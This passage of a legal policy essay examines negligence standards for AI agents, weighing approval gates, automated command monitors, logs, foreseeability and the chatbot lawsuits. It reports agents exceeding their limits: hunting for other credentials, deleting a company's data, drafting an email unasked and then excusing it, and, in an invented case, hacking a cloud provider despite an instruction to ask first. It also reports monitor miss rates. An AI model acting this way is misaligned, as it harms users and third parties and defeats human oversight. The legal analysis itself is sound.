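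Htin relies mainly on older evidence about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine despite signs that it is wrong. In a 2016 experiment, a robot guided people through a simulated fire. It had malfunctioned earlier, yet every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe one. People also become worse at noticing problems when they only have to watch. In 2018 a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a badly designed system.

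Under Htin's proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job for human abilities. The deployer might have to slow the person down, for example by making a judge write down reasons before seeing a computer's risk score. It would also have to train people on how the system fails as well as how it works.

This seems right for someone who has to approve hundreds of obscure commands, but it would go too far if it excused every approver. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that they exercise judgment when they understand what they are shown. If Heyneman had clicked "yes" when asked "Commit to paying 24,000 francs?", he would have made a real decision. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up the cases. A court should therefore ask whether an attentive person could have prevented the harm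 with the information and time available, given how many other requests they had to answer.

### Checks during the run

The automated reviews in Claude Code and Codex provide part of Yao's runtime grounding. Claude Code's check compares a risky command with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot influence it. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex reviews only actions that leave the sandbox.

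One case from Anthropic's records resembles the start of the PocketOS incident. An agent got a login error and began searching files for other digital keys it could use. The check is meant to block this, because the user may have intended those keys for a different job.

These checks add little burden. They use some extra computing, and in a test on 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless ones. It also caught 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90% of artificial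 cases of this general kind. Automated monitors always miss some misbehaviour, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment would still have gone through.

Anthropic also looked at sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison is weak because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

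Read literally, Yao's standard would fault a developer for relying on this check, because a gate requires the user's own confirmation. On Anthropic's figures, the developer would be liable for replacing a safeguard that stopped 14% of dangerous commands with one that stopped 89%, which would be a bad result. But detecting danger is different from obtaining consent. A program can recognise a destructive command more reliably than a tired user, while only Heyneman could say whether he wanted to spend 24,000 francs. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

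Users can also watch the agent and step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more often. In their own survey, 65% of developers wanted an agent to stop and check before it changed critical code, and 57% wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous. Grounding checks at those points would be sensible and would interrupt users far less often than a request before every command.

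These results do not show whether safeguards would work for companion chatbots. Claude Code's check examines commands, but a chatbot that encourages self-harm does the damage in its replies. A developer would need a different monitor for those replies and separate evidence that it works.

### Sources and uncertainty

Yao's concept of epistemic transparency covers both sources and confidence. Htin goes further and would treat the lack of such aids in a high-stakes system as a breach of duty.

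Showing sources can help users detect invented citations. If the interface in *Mata v. Avianca* had been required to link each court decision it cited to a legal database, the invented ones would have had no working link. Software that retrieves a document can usually record its source with little extra work, and a court can check whether it did.

It is less clear that confidence scores work. A model that invents a court decision may also give it a high score, which would make the invention more convincing. Even an accurate warning may not change what people do. The participants in the fire experiment had watched the robot malfunction, which should have been a stronger warning than a label on a screen, and they followed it anyway. Yao calls for controlled experiments on whether uncertainty displays help people trust AI to the right degree. It is hard to call a developer careless for omitting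 a display that might increase misplaced trust.

Some indirect evidence favours showing people what an agent will change. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were less likely to approve four types of risky action, including destructive commands. This may be because careful people are more likely to read diffs. Still, a list of the files an agent is about to delete is easier to act on than a statement that the agent is 85% confident.

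### Logs and the party that keeps them

A log prevents little harm by itself, though a company can use one to catch problems early. In a lawsuit, it is useful mainly as evidence. Codex can record the user's instructions, approval decisions, tool call results and blocked network connections, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI uses these records to work out whether a security alert came from expected behaviour, an honest mistake or something worse. However, customers have to configure the log export, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

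The draft email that Claude created without asking shows why such records matter. When Michael and Roesner asked for an explanation, Claude said it had inferred permission from their instructions. Without the technical record, which had a label stating that the action required no approval, they would have had only Claude's explanation.

A record of approval is also limited, because it shows that somebody clicked but not that they understood the request. Time stamps can help, because someone who approves a long request after half a second is unlikely to have considered it. Detailed logs also create a privacy risk, especially for companion chatbots, whose users may confide things they have told nobody else.

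The larger difficulty is that the developer or deployer most likely to be liable usually controls the log, and so has a reason to record little or to lose what it recorded. Yao would have courts respond with tools they already use against parties that destroy evidence. One is an adverse inference, which allows the jury to assume that a missing record would have hurt the party that should have kept it. Another is to shift the burden of proof. Suppose the log is missing in the backup example, and the customer claims that the agent never asked before deleting the files, while the developer claims that it did. Jurors may draw an adverse inference and side with the customer, but they do not have to. If the court shifts the burden instead, the developer must prove that the agent asked, and it loses the point if the jury cannot decide.

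These remedies fit a deleted log better than one that never existed, because they depend on someone having destroyed a record. Yao would therefore also treat a missing log as evidence of a defective design. That works if the developer controlled the recording. If the firm using the agent switched logging off, the missing log should count against that firm, even when it is the one suing.

Htin would go further and presume negligence whenever an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Htin describes a related rule in the EU's Product Liability Directive, under which a court presumes the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to show how an AI system caused the harm. The developer can use its logs to rebut that presumption. The rebuttal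 Htin proposes for negligence seems too easy, because a developer could prove that it had followed a standard even if its gate stopped only one dangerous command in seven.

### What courts could require now

A court could reasonably expect an agent that can destroy data or spend money to ask before taking the few actions that nobody can undo, and to tell the user what they could lose. For coding agents, the evidence is stronger for automated checks on risky commands than for frequent human approval, so a developer with a good check should not lose a case merely because no person approved the command. Companies should also have to keep logs, because they can do so with existing tools and victims will often have no other proof. It is fair to require agents that give professional advice to link to sources, but a requirement for confidence scores should wait for better evidence.

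The evidence on fatigue also favours precautions that work when nobody is paying attention, such as spending caps, permissions that expire and delayed deletion. Yao's standard allows for the first two, and users seem to want them. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were limits, better visibility or a way to undo mistakes. If Railway's 48-hour delay had covered the command that erased PocketOS's data, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion the next morning, even if nobody had read a request to approve it.

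## What a reasonable developer would know, foresee and do

A developer can build every safeguard on Yao's list into an agent and still be careless. Suppose the developer in the backup example had built a confirmation gate, found in testing that the agent sometimes got around it, and released the agent anyway. An expert who inspected the design would find the gate, but a test of the developer's care would also cover the decision to release the agent. A court would compare that decision with what a reasonable developer would have done.

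### Which developer is the comparison

If hardly any agents on the market ask before deleting storage, the choice of legal standard can decide the case. Under ordinary negligence law, the customer who lost the backups could argue that the whole industry had been too slow to adopt a precaution, as most tugboat owners had been with radios, and a jury could agree. Under the professional standard that courts apply to surgeons, the jury could consider only whether the developer had departed from what competent developers do. The customer would lose because the developer had not. In many states, the customer would also need a certificate from a member of the profession to start such a case.

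*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) argues that courts should defer to a profession's customs when its members rely heavily on judgment because the science is uncertain, that uncertainty makes some bad outcomes unavoidable, and society needs the service anyway. Medicine meets all three conditions. Some patients die despite good care, and jurors who knew about the death might blame the doctor too readily. Licences and codes of ethics are neither necessary nor sufficient for deference on this account, although Hurwitz and Lu found that courts mostly reserve this deference for licensed professions.

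AI developers clearly meet the condition about unavoidable harm, because a model only approximates the world. It is less clear whether their work takes enough judgment. They choose a network's structure and training settings largely by trial and error, but much of the other work is routine, and they can measure a model's errors on data held back from training. Ordinary software is harder to test, since a fault can be anywhere in the code. Choi doubts that society needs AI services in the way it needs doctors, and compares AI with early aviation, which was promising but neither safe nor essential.

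Choi therefore favours strict liability for now. Once AI is part of ordinary life, Choi would have courts apply the professional standard to work on which experts still disagree, and ordinary reasonable care where they have agreed on a baseline. That time may be close, because people use AI much more than they did in 2024. But wide use doesn't prove need, and Choi's test is closer to whether people would suffer badly if the service disappeared. Few would if they lost an agent that reduces cloud bills.

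Agents complicate this scheme because they combine a model with ordinary software that connects it to tools and limits what it can do. Choi argued in earlier work that software developers do deserve the professional standard. Together, the two arguments would make the developer strictly liable if the model misjudged the backups, but would let the developer rely on common practice if the fault lay in the software that should have stopped the deletion. The deletion had both causes, and it would be odd for the customer's chances of winning to depend on which one the complaint emphasised.

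Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose comparing the defendant with a "reasonable AI developer", a prudent expert who understands how its models fail. They would judge the people behind an AI system by how it works, treating the goals it pursues as evidence of their intent, its predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety design as evidence of their care. If an agent had logged a deletion as risky before going ahead with it, the developer could not claim that the risk was unforeseeable, just as a drug company cannot claim this about a side effect that appeared in its own trials.

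This comparison is stricter than one with an ordinary firm, and it builds on an existing rule that people with superior knowledge must use it. It doesn't let the industry set its own standard, because a jury could still find that every expert in the field had been careless.

The argument is much weaker for what Mukherjee and Chang call embedded knowledge, the information a model absorbs from its training data. Training data drawn from much of the internet includes documents about almost every known danger. If a developer counted as knowing all of that, almost everything would be foreseeable. Mukherjee and Chang leave the limits for courts to develop. A sensible limit would be to count only what the developer learned, or should have learned, from tests, logs and reports. Courts would also have to treat a failure to look for risks as careless in itself, because otherwise a developer that ran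 no checks would have no record of warnings to count against it.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, considers whether the standard should be higher for specialised agents. The law expects human agents to use any special skills they have. By analogy, an agent built for tax returns should prepare them better than a general-purpose assistant. But Kolt warns that a higher standard might lead well-resourced companies such as OpenAI and Google to avoid building specialised agents, leaving them to smaller companies whose agents would be less reliable and less safe.

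Kolt bases this on reasoning about incentives, not on observation of what companies do. The danger also depends on what triggers the higher standard. If the label "specialised" triggers it, a large company can escape by selling a general-purpose agent that also does tax returns. If the advertised task triggers it, the company would have to give up the tax business to avoid the standard, whatever it calls the agent. A company that can afford thorough testing has less reason to give up that business than a small one.

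### Care from training to the first accident

Under the law on human agents, people can be liable for carelessly choosing, training, keeping or supervising someone who works for them. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under that rule, the duty of care would begin before release and continue afterwards.

During training, the developer chooses what the model learns from and what it learns to refuse. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports the views of more than twenty lawyers, academics and officials. They thought a model developer could reasonably train its model to follow instructions and refuse illegal or harmful acts. For an agent that cleans up storage, the training data should probably also include old, untouched files that turn out to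 matter.

Before release, the developer should test whether the agent disobeys instructions or takes unsafe actions, and add safeguards if the results are poor. Mukherjee and Chang would count it as strong evidence of carelessness if the developer failed to do red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or used a filter that users can easily get around when a sturdier one was available. A good test score isn't enough, because test data often differ from the data a system handles in use, and Choi notes that real performance is often worse than the score predicts. Following a published standard can be evidence of care.

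Limits on tools and permissions don't require the developer to predict any particular mistake. An agent that cannot permanently delete anything cannot destroy backups, whether it misreads a label, follows a malicious instruction or fails in a way nobody foresaw. IMDA notes that an agent's autonomy can be a design choice, as when a developer gives it a tool for using a web browser. A developer who grants a broad power for convenience therefore has to justify it by what the power adds.

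After release, the developer has to keep monitoring the model, because the conditions in which it is used can change even if the model doesn't. Choi gives the example of a medical system trained in a well-equipped hospital and then moved to a poorly resourced one. Kolt discusses proposals for continuously tracking and logging what agents do, but cautions that agents act too fast and at too large a scale for ordinary supervision. A reasonable developer would probably need automated monitors and people to investigate what they flag.

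Accidents also change what a developer should know. Within weeks of the PocketOS deletion, IMDA's paper cited a report of an AI agent deleting a company's database as an example of what agents can do. A developer whose agent later does the same will struggle to call it unimaginable. After such an accident, reasonable care might mean suspending the agent's power to delete until the developer understands the cause, and warning other customers who have granted that power.

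### Dividing the work of being careful

IMDA's working group tested its ideas on an invented accident. Alice tells an AI agent made by Company Y to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The details it needs about her are in a document stored with a cloud company, Z, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into Z's servers to get them. This causes further downtime and exposes the documents of other people, some of whom become victims of identity theft. Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything with a high impact. Its recorded reasoning shows that it recognised the hack as high-impact but went ahead without asking because Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

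The table summarises what each party controlled and what care might have required of it.

| Party | What it controlled | What care might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, safety tests and built-in limits | Train the model to obey instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclose where it still fails |
| Maker of the browser tool | The tool and access to it | Perhaps block sites already known to be harmful, although the tool worked as intended |
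| Company Y | The agent's instructions, tools and approval steps | Test for disobedience and illegal acts, add safeguards where needed, and give users a way to supervise |
| Alice | Her instructions and approvals | Tell the agent when to ask, and perhaps watch what it does |
| Cloud company Z | Its own security | Take normal security measures, and perhaps guard against agents in particular |

Alice did about as much as anyone could expect of what IMDA calls a "reasonable non-technical user". If she had to stay up until midnight to watch the agent, there would be little point in using it. The tool maker also seems unlikely to be responsible, unless it could have blocked the route the agent took. That leaves Company Y and the model developer, and the working group disagreed about how to divide responsibility between companies in their positions.

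Some members would expect model developers to deal only with general risks, such as false statements and leaked data, because they cannot anticipate every use. Others replied that model developers have the most control over how a model behaves. A model developer's responsibility probably depends on the error. Almost every user needs an agent to follow an explicit instruction to ask first, so the model developer should have worked on that. If a hospital's agent doesn't know which operations the hospital treats as urgent, the hospital or the company that adapted the agent for it was better placed to prevent the mistake.

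Model developers often don't know how others will use a model, and those others don't know how it tends to fail. IMDA therefore includes disclosure among the reasonable precautions, for example telling companies further down the chain how often a model asks for confirmation. Company Y gave only a general warning that agents may behave unexpectedly, which is much less useful, and said that users remained responsible for whatever the agent did. Z never agreed to those terms, so they should not defeat its claim, though the working group thought such disclaimers might narrow the duty a company owes. If courts applied the professional standard, customers could not waive malpractice claims by contract.

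Z faces another difficulty under Singapore law, which requires a sufficiently close relationship before one party owes another a duty of care. Company Y had no dealings with Z about the agent, and a duty to everyone whose servers the agent might attack would come close to a duty to the whole world. The broad American duty not to create unreasonable risks would make this part of Z's claim easier.

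Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that victims also differ in how much control they had. Someone who chooses to ride in an autonomous car has some influence over the risk, whereas a hospital patient may not know that an AI system is involved. A court could reasonably ask whether the car's owner had used it sensibly, but it would have no comparable question for the patient. In the backup example, the firm that gave the agent permission to delete things is like the car's owner, and its customer is like the patient.

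Kolt would allocate liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to pay for it. The ability to prevent harm is a good guide to who was careless. Using it also avoids a perverse incentive in the law on human agents, where an employer may reduce its liability by controlling less of the work. But the ability to pay doesn't show that a company was careless, though it is a reason for strict liability or compulsory insurance.

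### The defence that nobody could have predicted it

Developers will often argue that an error was unforeseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) explains that foreseeability matters at three stages of an American negligence case. In most states, the judge considers it when deciding whether the defendant owed the victim a duty. Jurors then decide whether the defendant was careless, based on how likely and how serious the risk looked beforehand. They consider foreseeability again when deciding whether the injury was too remote from that carelessness.

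Judges have long disagreed about whether foreseeability belongs under duty or remoteness. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, a 1928 New York case, a railway guard accidentally dislodged a package of fireworks, which fell, exploded and injured a woman some distance away. The majority held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody would have expected the guard's act to endanger her. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a general duty of care and that foreseeability helps decide whether the harm was too remote.

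A victim can show that the defendant was careless without proving that anyone could have predicted the exact injury. If two friends drive home equally drunk, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, they were equally careless because they took the same risk. The details can matter more at the other two stages. Most state courts look at the particular injury or risk when deciding whether there was a duty, and a claim can fail as too remote if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events.

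According to IMDA, Singapore law requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but generally not the way it happened. Its example is a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed the agent may not have expected theft, but it should have expected that the agent could cause financial loss, and that may be enough to meet this requirement.

This example shows that whether two harms are of the same type can depend on how we describe them. Theft and a bad trade are the same type of harm if we call both "financial loss", but not if we call the theft "stealing from strangers". The working group acknowledged that the line can be hard to draw. In Alice's case, some members thought that hacking a cloud company was arguably an abnormal escalation from booking a class.

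The developer of a widely used agent has less excuse than any one of its customers, because it can see the whole market. In the backup example, each firm had a 2% chance of a disastrous deletion in a year. If the developer had a hundred such customers with independent risks, the chance that at least one of them would suffer such a loss was

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

No firm had much reason to expect this particular loss, but the developer should have expected a loss somewhere, even though it could not have predicted where.

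Some members of the working group went further and argued that because everyone knows agents do unexpected things, the unexpected is itself foreseeable. Taken literally, this would make developers liable for any harm at all. The paper notes that foreseeability would remain a problem unless someone defined the type of harm. Abungu reports a more moderate view from Herbosch, that liability is possible as long as a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Herbosch thinks negligence law needs only targeted changes to cope with AI, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable however careful it had been.

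### Abungu's reform

Abungu worries most about the duty stage, because a judge who finds no duty ends the case before a jury hears it. Under Abungu's proposal, courts would keep any rule that already lets victims establish foreseeability fairly easily. Where judges now study the facts closely before recognising a duty, they would use broad categories instead. Juries would continue to decide questions of carelessness and remoteness, so that developers could still defend themselves on the facts.

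The effect would differ by state. Oregon courts effectively presume foreseeability at the duty stage, so they would not have to change. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty but allow policy arguments to defeat it, and Abungu would accept only extraordinary arguments, such as national security. New York courts, which examine the circumstances of each case, would instead recognise a duty whenever the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an agent (its pursuit of goals that people did not intend) caused personal injury.

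In Abungu's example, an agent that schedules surgeries for a hospital puts a heart patient too low on the list, and the patient dies. In a state where courts examine the facts closely, the developer could say that the error came from an unusual interaction between its software and the hospital's data, and the judge might dismiss the claim. Under the reform, a jury would hear the claim, and the developer could show how it had tested the agent and argue that the death was too remote.

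The reason for favouring victims is that developers made their systems unpredictable. They could have used simpler models that people can follow, such as decision trees, but chose large neural networks because these perform better. They also chose to set a goal and let the system find its own way to reach it. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" and argues that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they engineered. The fact that every company builds models this way does not excuse them, since common practice can be careless. Abungu also does not accept heavy spending on research into how models work as an excuse, seeing it as a reaction to a problem that companies created by putting performance first.

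The argument is stronger for some choices than for others. Nobody knows how to build a general-purpose agent from decision trees, so the real alternative to the chosen model may be to build no agent at all. But the developer of a storage agent could easily have withheld the power to delete permanently, and it is fair to fault the developer for granting it.

In work that Abungu discusses, the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that a duty without foreseeability demands too much and does little good, because people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still count later in the case, and that a broader duty might encourage generally safer designs. The permission limits described above are an example of such a design.

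It is uncertain how much the reform would change. Choi's earlier work described a modern trend towards a very broad duty. If so, judges would dismiss few claims at this stage even without the reform. Abungu relies on a 2011 survey of American case law, which found that nearly all state courts considered foreseeability when deciding duty, and Abungu adds that little has changed since. Both accounts can be true if judges consider whether the harm was foreseeable and usually find that it was. But Kentucky moved away from a fact-specific test mainly because its judges had been ending too many cases early, so the problem is real in some places. The reform also covers only personal injury, so it would not help the customer who lost the backups, or Heyneman, who lost money.

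### What California's AB 316 bars

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, developers and users of an AI system cannot argue in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They keep their other defences, and the statute expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

In the backup example, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had decided on its own to delete the files. It could still argue that thousands of test runs had given it no reason to expect such a deletion, and that the firm had been careless in giving the agent access to its customers' data. If the jury assigned 40% of the fault to the firm for that carelessness, a developer liable only for its own share would owe $1.8 million of the $3 million loss.

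The statute doesn't create a duty of care, and the victim must still prove carelessness. A good lawyer can also recast the forbidden argument, "the agent acted by itself", as the permitted "no reasonable developer would have expected the agent to do this", which is the defence that Abungu wants to restrict. The distinction still has some value, because the developer has to support the permitted argument with evidence of what it tested and knew, and the victim can answer with the developer's logs and incident reports.

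### Duty in the chatbot cases

The most closely watched rulings and complaints so far concern chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the mother's claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed, including negligence. At that stage, a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. On that assumption, the judge accepted that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the chatbot to the public, which was enough for a duty of care under Florida law. She did not require the mother to show that anyone could have predicted the particular conversations. Florida's rule is therefore already close to what Abungu wants for states such as New York.

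Mukherjee and Chang emphasise that the court looked at the chatbot's design, including its allegedly addictive feedback loops and lack of age checks. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but the judge was not prepared to accept this at that early stage. Mukherjee and Chang see the order as support for judging a developer's care by its design choices. The order shows that a court will consider such a claim, but no court found that the product was addictive or that its design caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide those questions.

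In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages in his conversations for self-harm, but nobody intervened. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It blamed misuse of the product and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times.

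If the parents prove that the software flagged those messages, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang have this kind of evidence in mind. Whether OpenAI was careless would also depend on how many of its flags are false alarms and what it could have done about the real ones. The parents would still have to prove that a reasonable response would have prevented their son's death.

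State governments are now suing too. Florida's complaint against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, includes a negligence count, and in November California alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Both complaints contain allegations that the states still have to prove, so they don't establish what OpenAI knew or should have done.

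## The objection that the standard is too vague

A developer that a state accuses of inadequate safeguards can fairly ask which safeguards would have been adequate. Critics object to reasonable-care standards for AI because negligence law doesn't list them. People can obey a duty only if they can find out beforehand what it requires, and the word "reasonable" doesn't tell them. In an older trade, they could look at what careful competitors do, but AI development has few settled practices. Jurors without technical training, who already know that the harm happened, therefore decide what was reasonable. On this view, companies will respond by adding safeguards that do little, keeping useful products off the market, or treating the outcome of lawsuits as a matter of luck.

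### The dispute over SB 1047

California's legislature tried to write reasonable care into a statute in 2024. The clause of SB 1047 that Choi quotes would have required developers to write safety protocols reflecting a duty "to take reasonable care" not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. Technology leaders opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main complaint was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of considering how people used them, not that it was vague.

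Developers still owed the duty after the veto. Choi had pointed out a few days earlier that courts can hear negligence claims against AI developers without new legislation. Anyone who found the clause too vague should find the present law at least as vague, since it applies the same test and doesn't require a written protocol.

The policy writer Dean Ball, who criticised the bill's approach to liability, is more concerned with who decides these cases. In essays on AI liability and later exchanges about them, Ball argues that judges and juries are badly suited to technical questions, and that lawyers would stretch a term like "critical harm" to cover ordinary business. Ball wants contracts to allocate more of the risk, and would give companies that follow industry standards what amounts to a safe harbour from liability.

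Contracts can settle many questions between a developer and its customers, but they do little for outsiders. Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, had no contract with anyone involved. Removing tort law would have made his legal position certain, but it would have left him with no claim. Ball accepts that contracts leave some harms to third parties unaddressed, including catastrophes, so the disagreement is partly about how common such harms are.

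### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which state exactly what people must do, from standards, which leave the details to later judgement. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, give a speed limit of 45 miles per hour as an example of a rule. The law on spills in grocery shops is a standard, because it requires the shop to take reasonable care in the circumstances rather than to mop the floor within, say, three minutes.

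A legislature could write a rule for the backup case that required an agent to get a person's approval before deleting more than a gigabyte of data. A developer could check in an afternoon whether its agent complied. But an agent that deleted 900 megabytes at a time would comply, and so would one whose users approved everything without reading it.

The rule would also become outdated quickly. If a legislature had required human approval for each dangerous command in 2024, developers could not now rely on automated checks, which stopped far more dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. A court applying a standard can consider the newer evidence. However, a developer may not learn what the standard required until it loses a case.

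Legislatures can combine specific rules with a general standard. Road traffic law sets speed limits and also prohibits careless driving, and a driver can be careless while staying under the limit. Specific rules work best for conduct that recurs in much the same form, so they are better suited to permanent deletion than to the tone of an agent's emails.

Choi agrees with the critics that reasonableness works less well where experts are deeply divided. Years of attempts to define reasonable software development have not succeeded. But Choi had some hope that commercial AI developers would agree on good practice, because they are few and use similar methods. Makers of coding agents have since moved toward agreement. The critics' point about unsettled practice is stronger for consumer agents, which still differ a good deal in when they ask permission.

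### Too much care or too little

An uncertain standard can make companies overcautious, as the backup example shows. In that example, a gate that users hardly read cost $20,000 a year and prevented only $9,000 of a $60,000 expected loss. Suppose the developer thinks a jury is 50% likely to find it careless for omitting the gate, and expects that it would then have to pay for every bad deletion. Omitting the gate would cost it 0.5 × $60,000 = $30,000 a year in expected damages. If installing the gate would protect it from liability, the developer will spend $20,000 a year to prevent $9,000 of harm.

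The result depends on how courts treat causation. If the developer must pay only for deletions that the gate would have stopped, it expects to lose 0.5 × $9,000 = $4,500 by leaving this gate out. That is less than the gate costs, so the developer will not install it. But under this rule, the same uncertainty also discourages good safeguards. A gate that users do read prevents $45,000 of losses. If the developer thinks a jury is only 40% likely to fault it for omitting that gate, it expects to save 0.4 × $45,000 = $18,000 by installing it, which is less than the gate costs. Uncertainty distorts decisions, as the critics argue, but it can make a company too careless as easily as too cautious.

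### How ordinary people judge what is reasonable

These distortions shrink if developers can predict what jurors will think. Jurors get little help from the judge. Gilles (2001) observes in *On Determining Negligence* that standard jury instructions typically leave the reasonable person undefined, while appeal courts typically explain negligence in terms of costs and benefits. Jaeger (2021) cites a mock-jury study in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* in which fewer than 40% of participants could identify the definition of negligence in a multiple-choice question.

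Patel and colleagues surveyed 500 people about 25 quantities that matter in law, asking about half of them for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal one. Agreement on what was reasonable varied widely between questions. At least half of the people asked for a reasonable number of yearly data breaches at a technology company gave the same number. The median answer for the share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features was 15%, and about half of the answers lay between 10% and 20%. A carmaker that spent 12% could not be sure whether it had met the standard. Real jurors might agree more closely, because they would hear evidence and discuss it with each other, which the people surveyed did not.

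An earlier study by Kevin Tobia, which supplied thirteen of the questions, found that people's idea of a reasonable amount usually fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal. A developer that does slightly better than its competitors may therefore be fairly safe from liability, even if it falls well short of the ideal.

Jaeger tested more directly what sways people. In the first of four experiments, 99 participants acted as jurors in four invented accident cases. They learned whether 10% or 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken a certain precaution, and whether the precaution was worth its cost under Hand's formula. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) reports that negligence ratings on a 21-point scale averaged 15.3 when the precaution was common and 10.3 when it was rare, while cost-justification moved them by only 1.1 points,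 which could easily have been due to chance. In all four experiments, information about other people's behaviour affected the judgements and information about cost-justification did not.

This makes the standard more predictable than its wording suggests, because a developer can find out what its competitors do. It also means that jurors may be easier on a backward industry than the law intends. Courts have said since *The T.J. Hooper* that a whole trade can be careless, but a customer suing over a missing gate would find it harder to win if few agents had one.

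Five later experiments with 1,046 participants complicate this picture. In one, which Jaeger describes in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), a farmer chose a cheap farming method that risked a landslide, and a landslide destroyed a neighbour's barn. Different participants read that the safer method would have cost $6 or $100,000 more, that the chance of a landslide was 0.2% or 20%, and that the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000. Participants judged the farmer more harshly when the safer method would have cost only $6 more. Cost may have mattered this time because the two amounts were so far apart. Participants also judged the farmer more harshly when a landslide was more likely, whether or not the safer method was worth its cost. The value of the barn had no significant effect.

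The experiment also suggests that knowing the outcome does not make people ignore the risk the defendant faced beforehand. Every participant knew that the barn had been destroyed, yet they still distinguished a small risk from a large one. The critics could answer that participants were told the exact probability. In a trial over deleted backups, jurors would have to estimate the risk from conflicting testimony, so hindsight could influence them more.

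Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (2001) gives the critics better support. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service considered a series of accidents. They did not apply negligence rules properly, and they made more mistakes than state judges did. Their errors were greatest when the probability was low and the loss was large, as in the backup case. They also penalised companies for having weighed safety against cost at all, so a developer that carefully worked out whether a gate was worth $20,000 might do worse in front of a jury than one that never considered it. Jaeger's later results also support the critics, since the balance of costs and benefits clearly influenced participants when the defendant was an individual but not when it was a company.

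In these experiments, people read a short description alone, which is still quite different from sitting on a jury. Diamond and Salerno, in *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases*, conclude that real juries usually evaluate conflicting evidence in reasonable ways, though their strategies occasionally mislead them. The experiments also did not involve AI agents, and jurors might be harder on a company's software than on a farmer.

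A developer could try to predict jurors' judgments more cheaply by asking a chatbot. Arbel suggests that judges, regulators and poorer litigants could use AI models as a kind of dictionary of what people find reasonable. When Arbel gave models Jaeger's accident cases, common practice affected their ratings more than cost did, as it had with people. But both effects were too large. The effect of common practice was about twice as large as in people, and the effect of cost about four times as large. The 26 models that Patel and colleagues tested broadly tracked human answers, but their answers were too similar to each other and tended to favour companies. Their median answer for a carmaker's safety spending was 5% of profits, a third of what people thought reasonable. A developer that relied on such answers might be confident in a prediction that was badly wrong.

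### Whether a checklist would help

Yao presents the Reasonable Agent Standard as easier to apply than a general test of reasonableness, because it depends on the "presence or absence" of required safeguards. Logging nearly fits this description, since a court can establish whether a developer kept a tamper-evident record without deciding how much care was appropriate.

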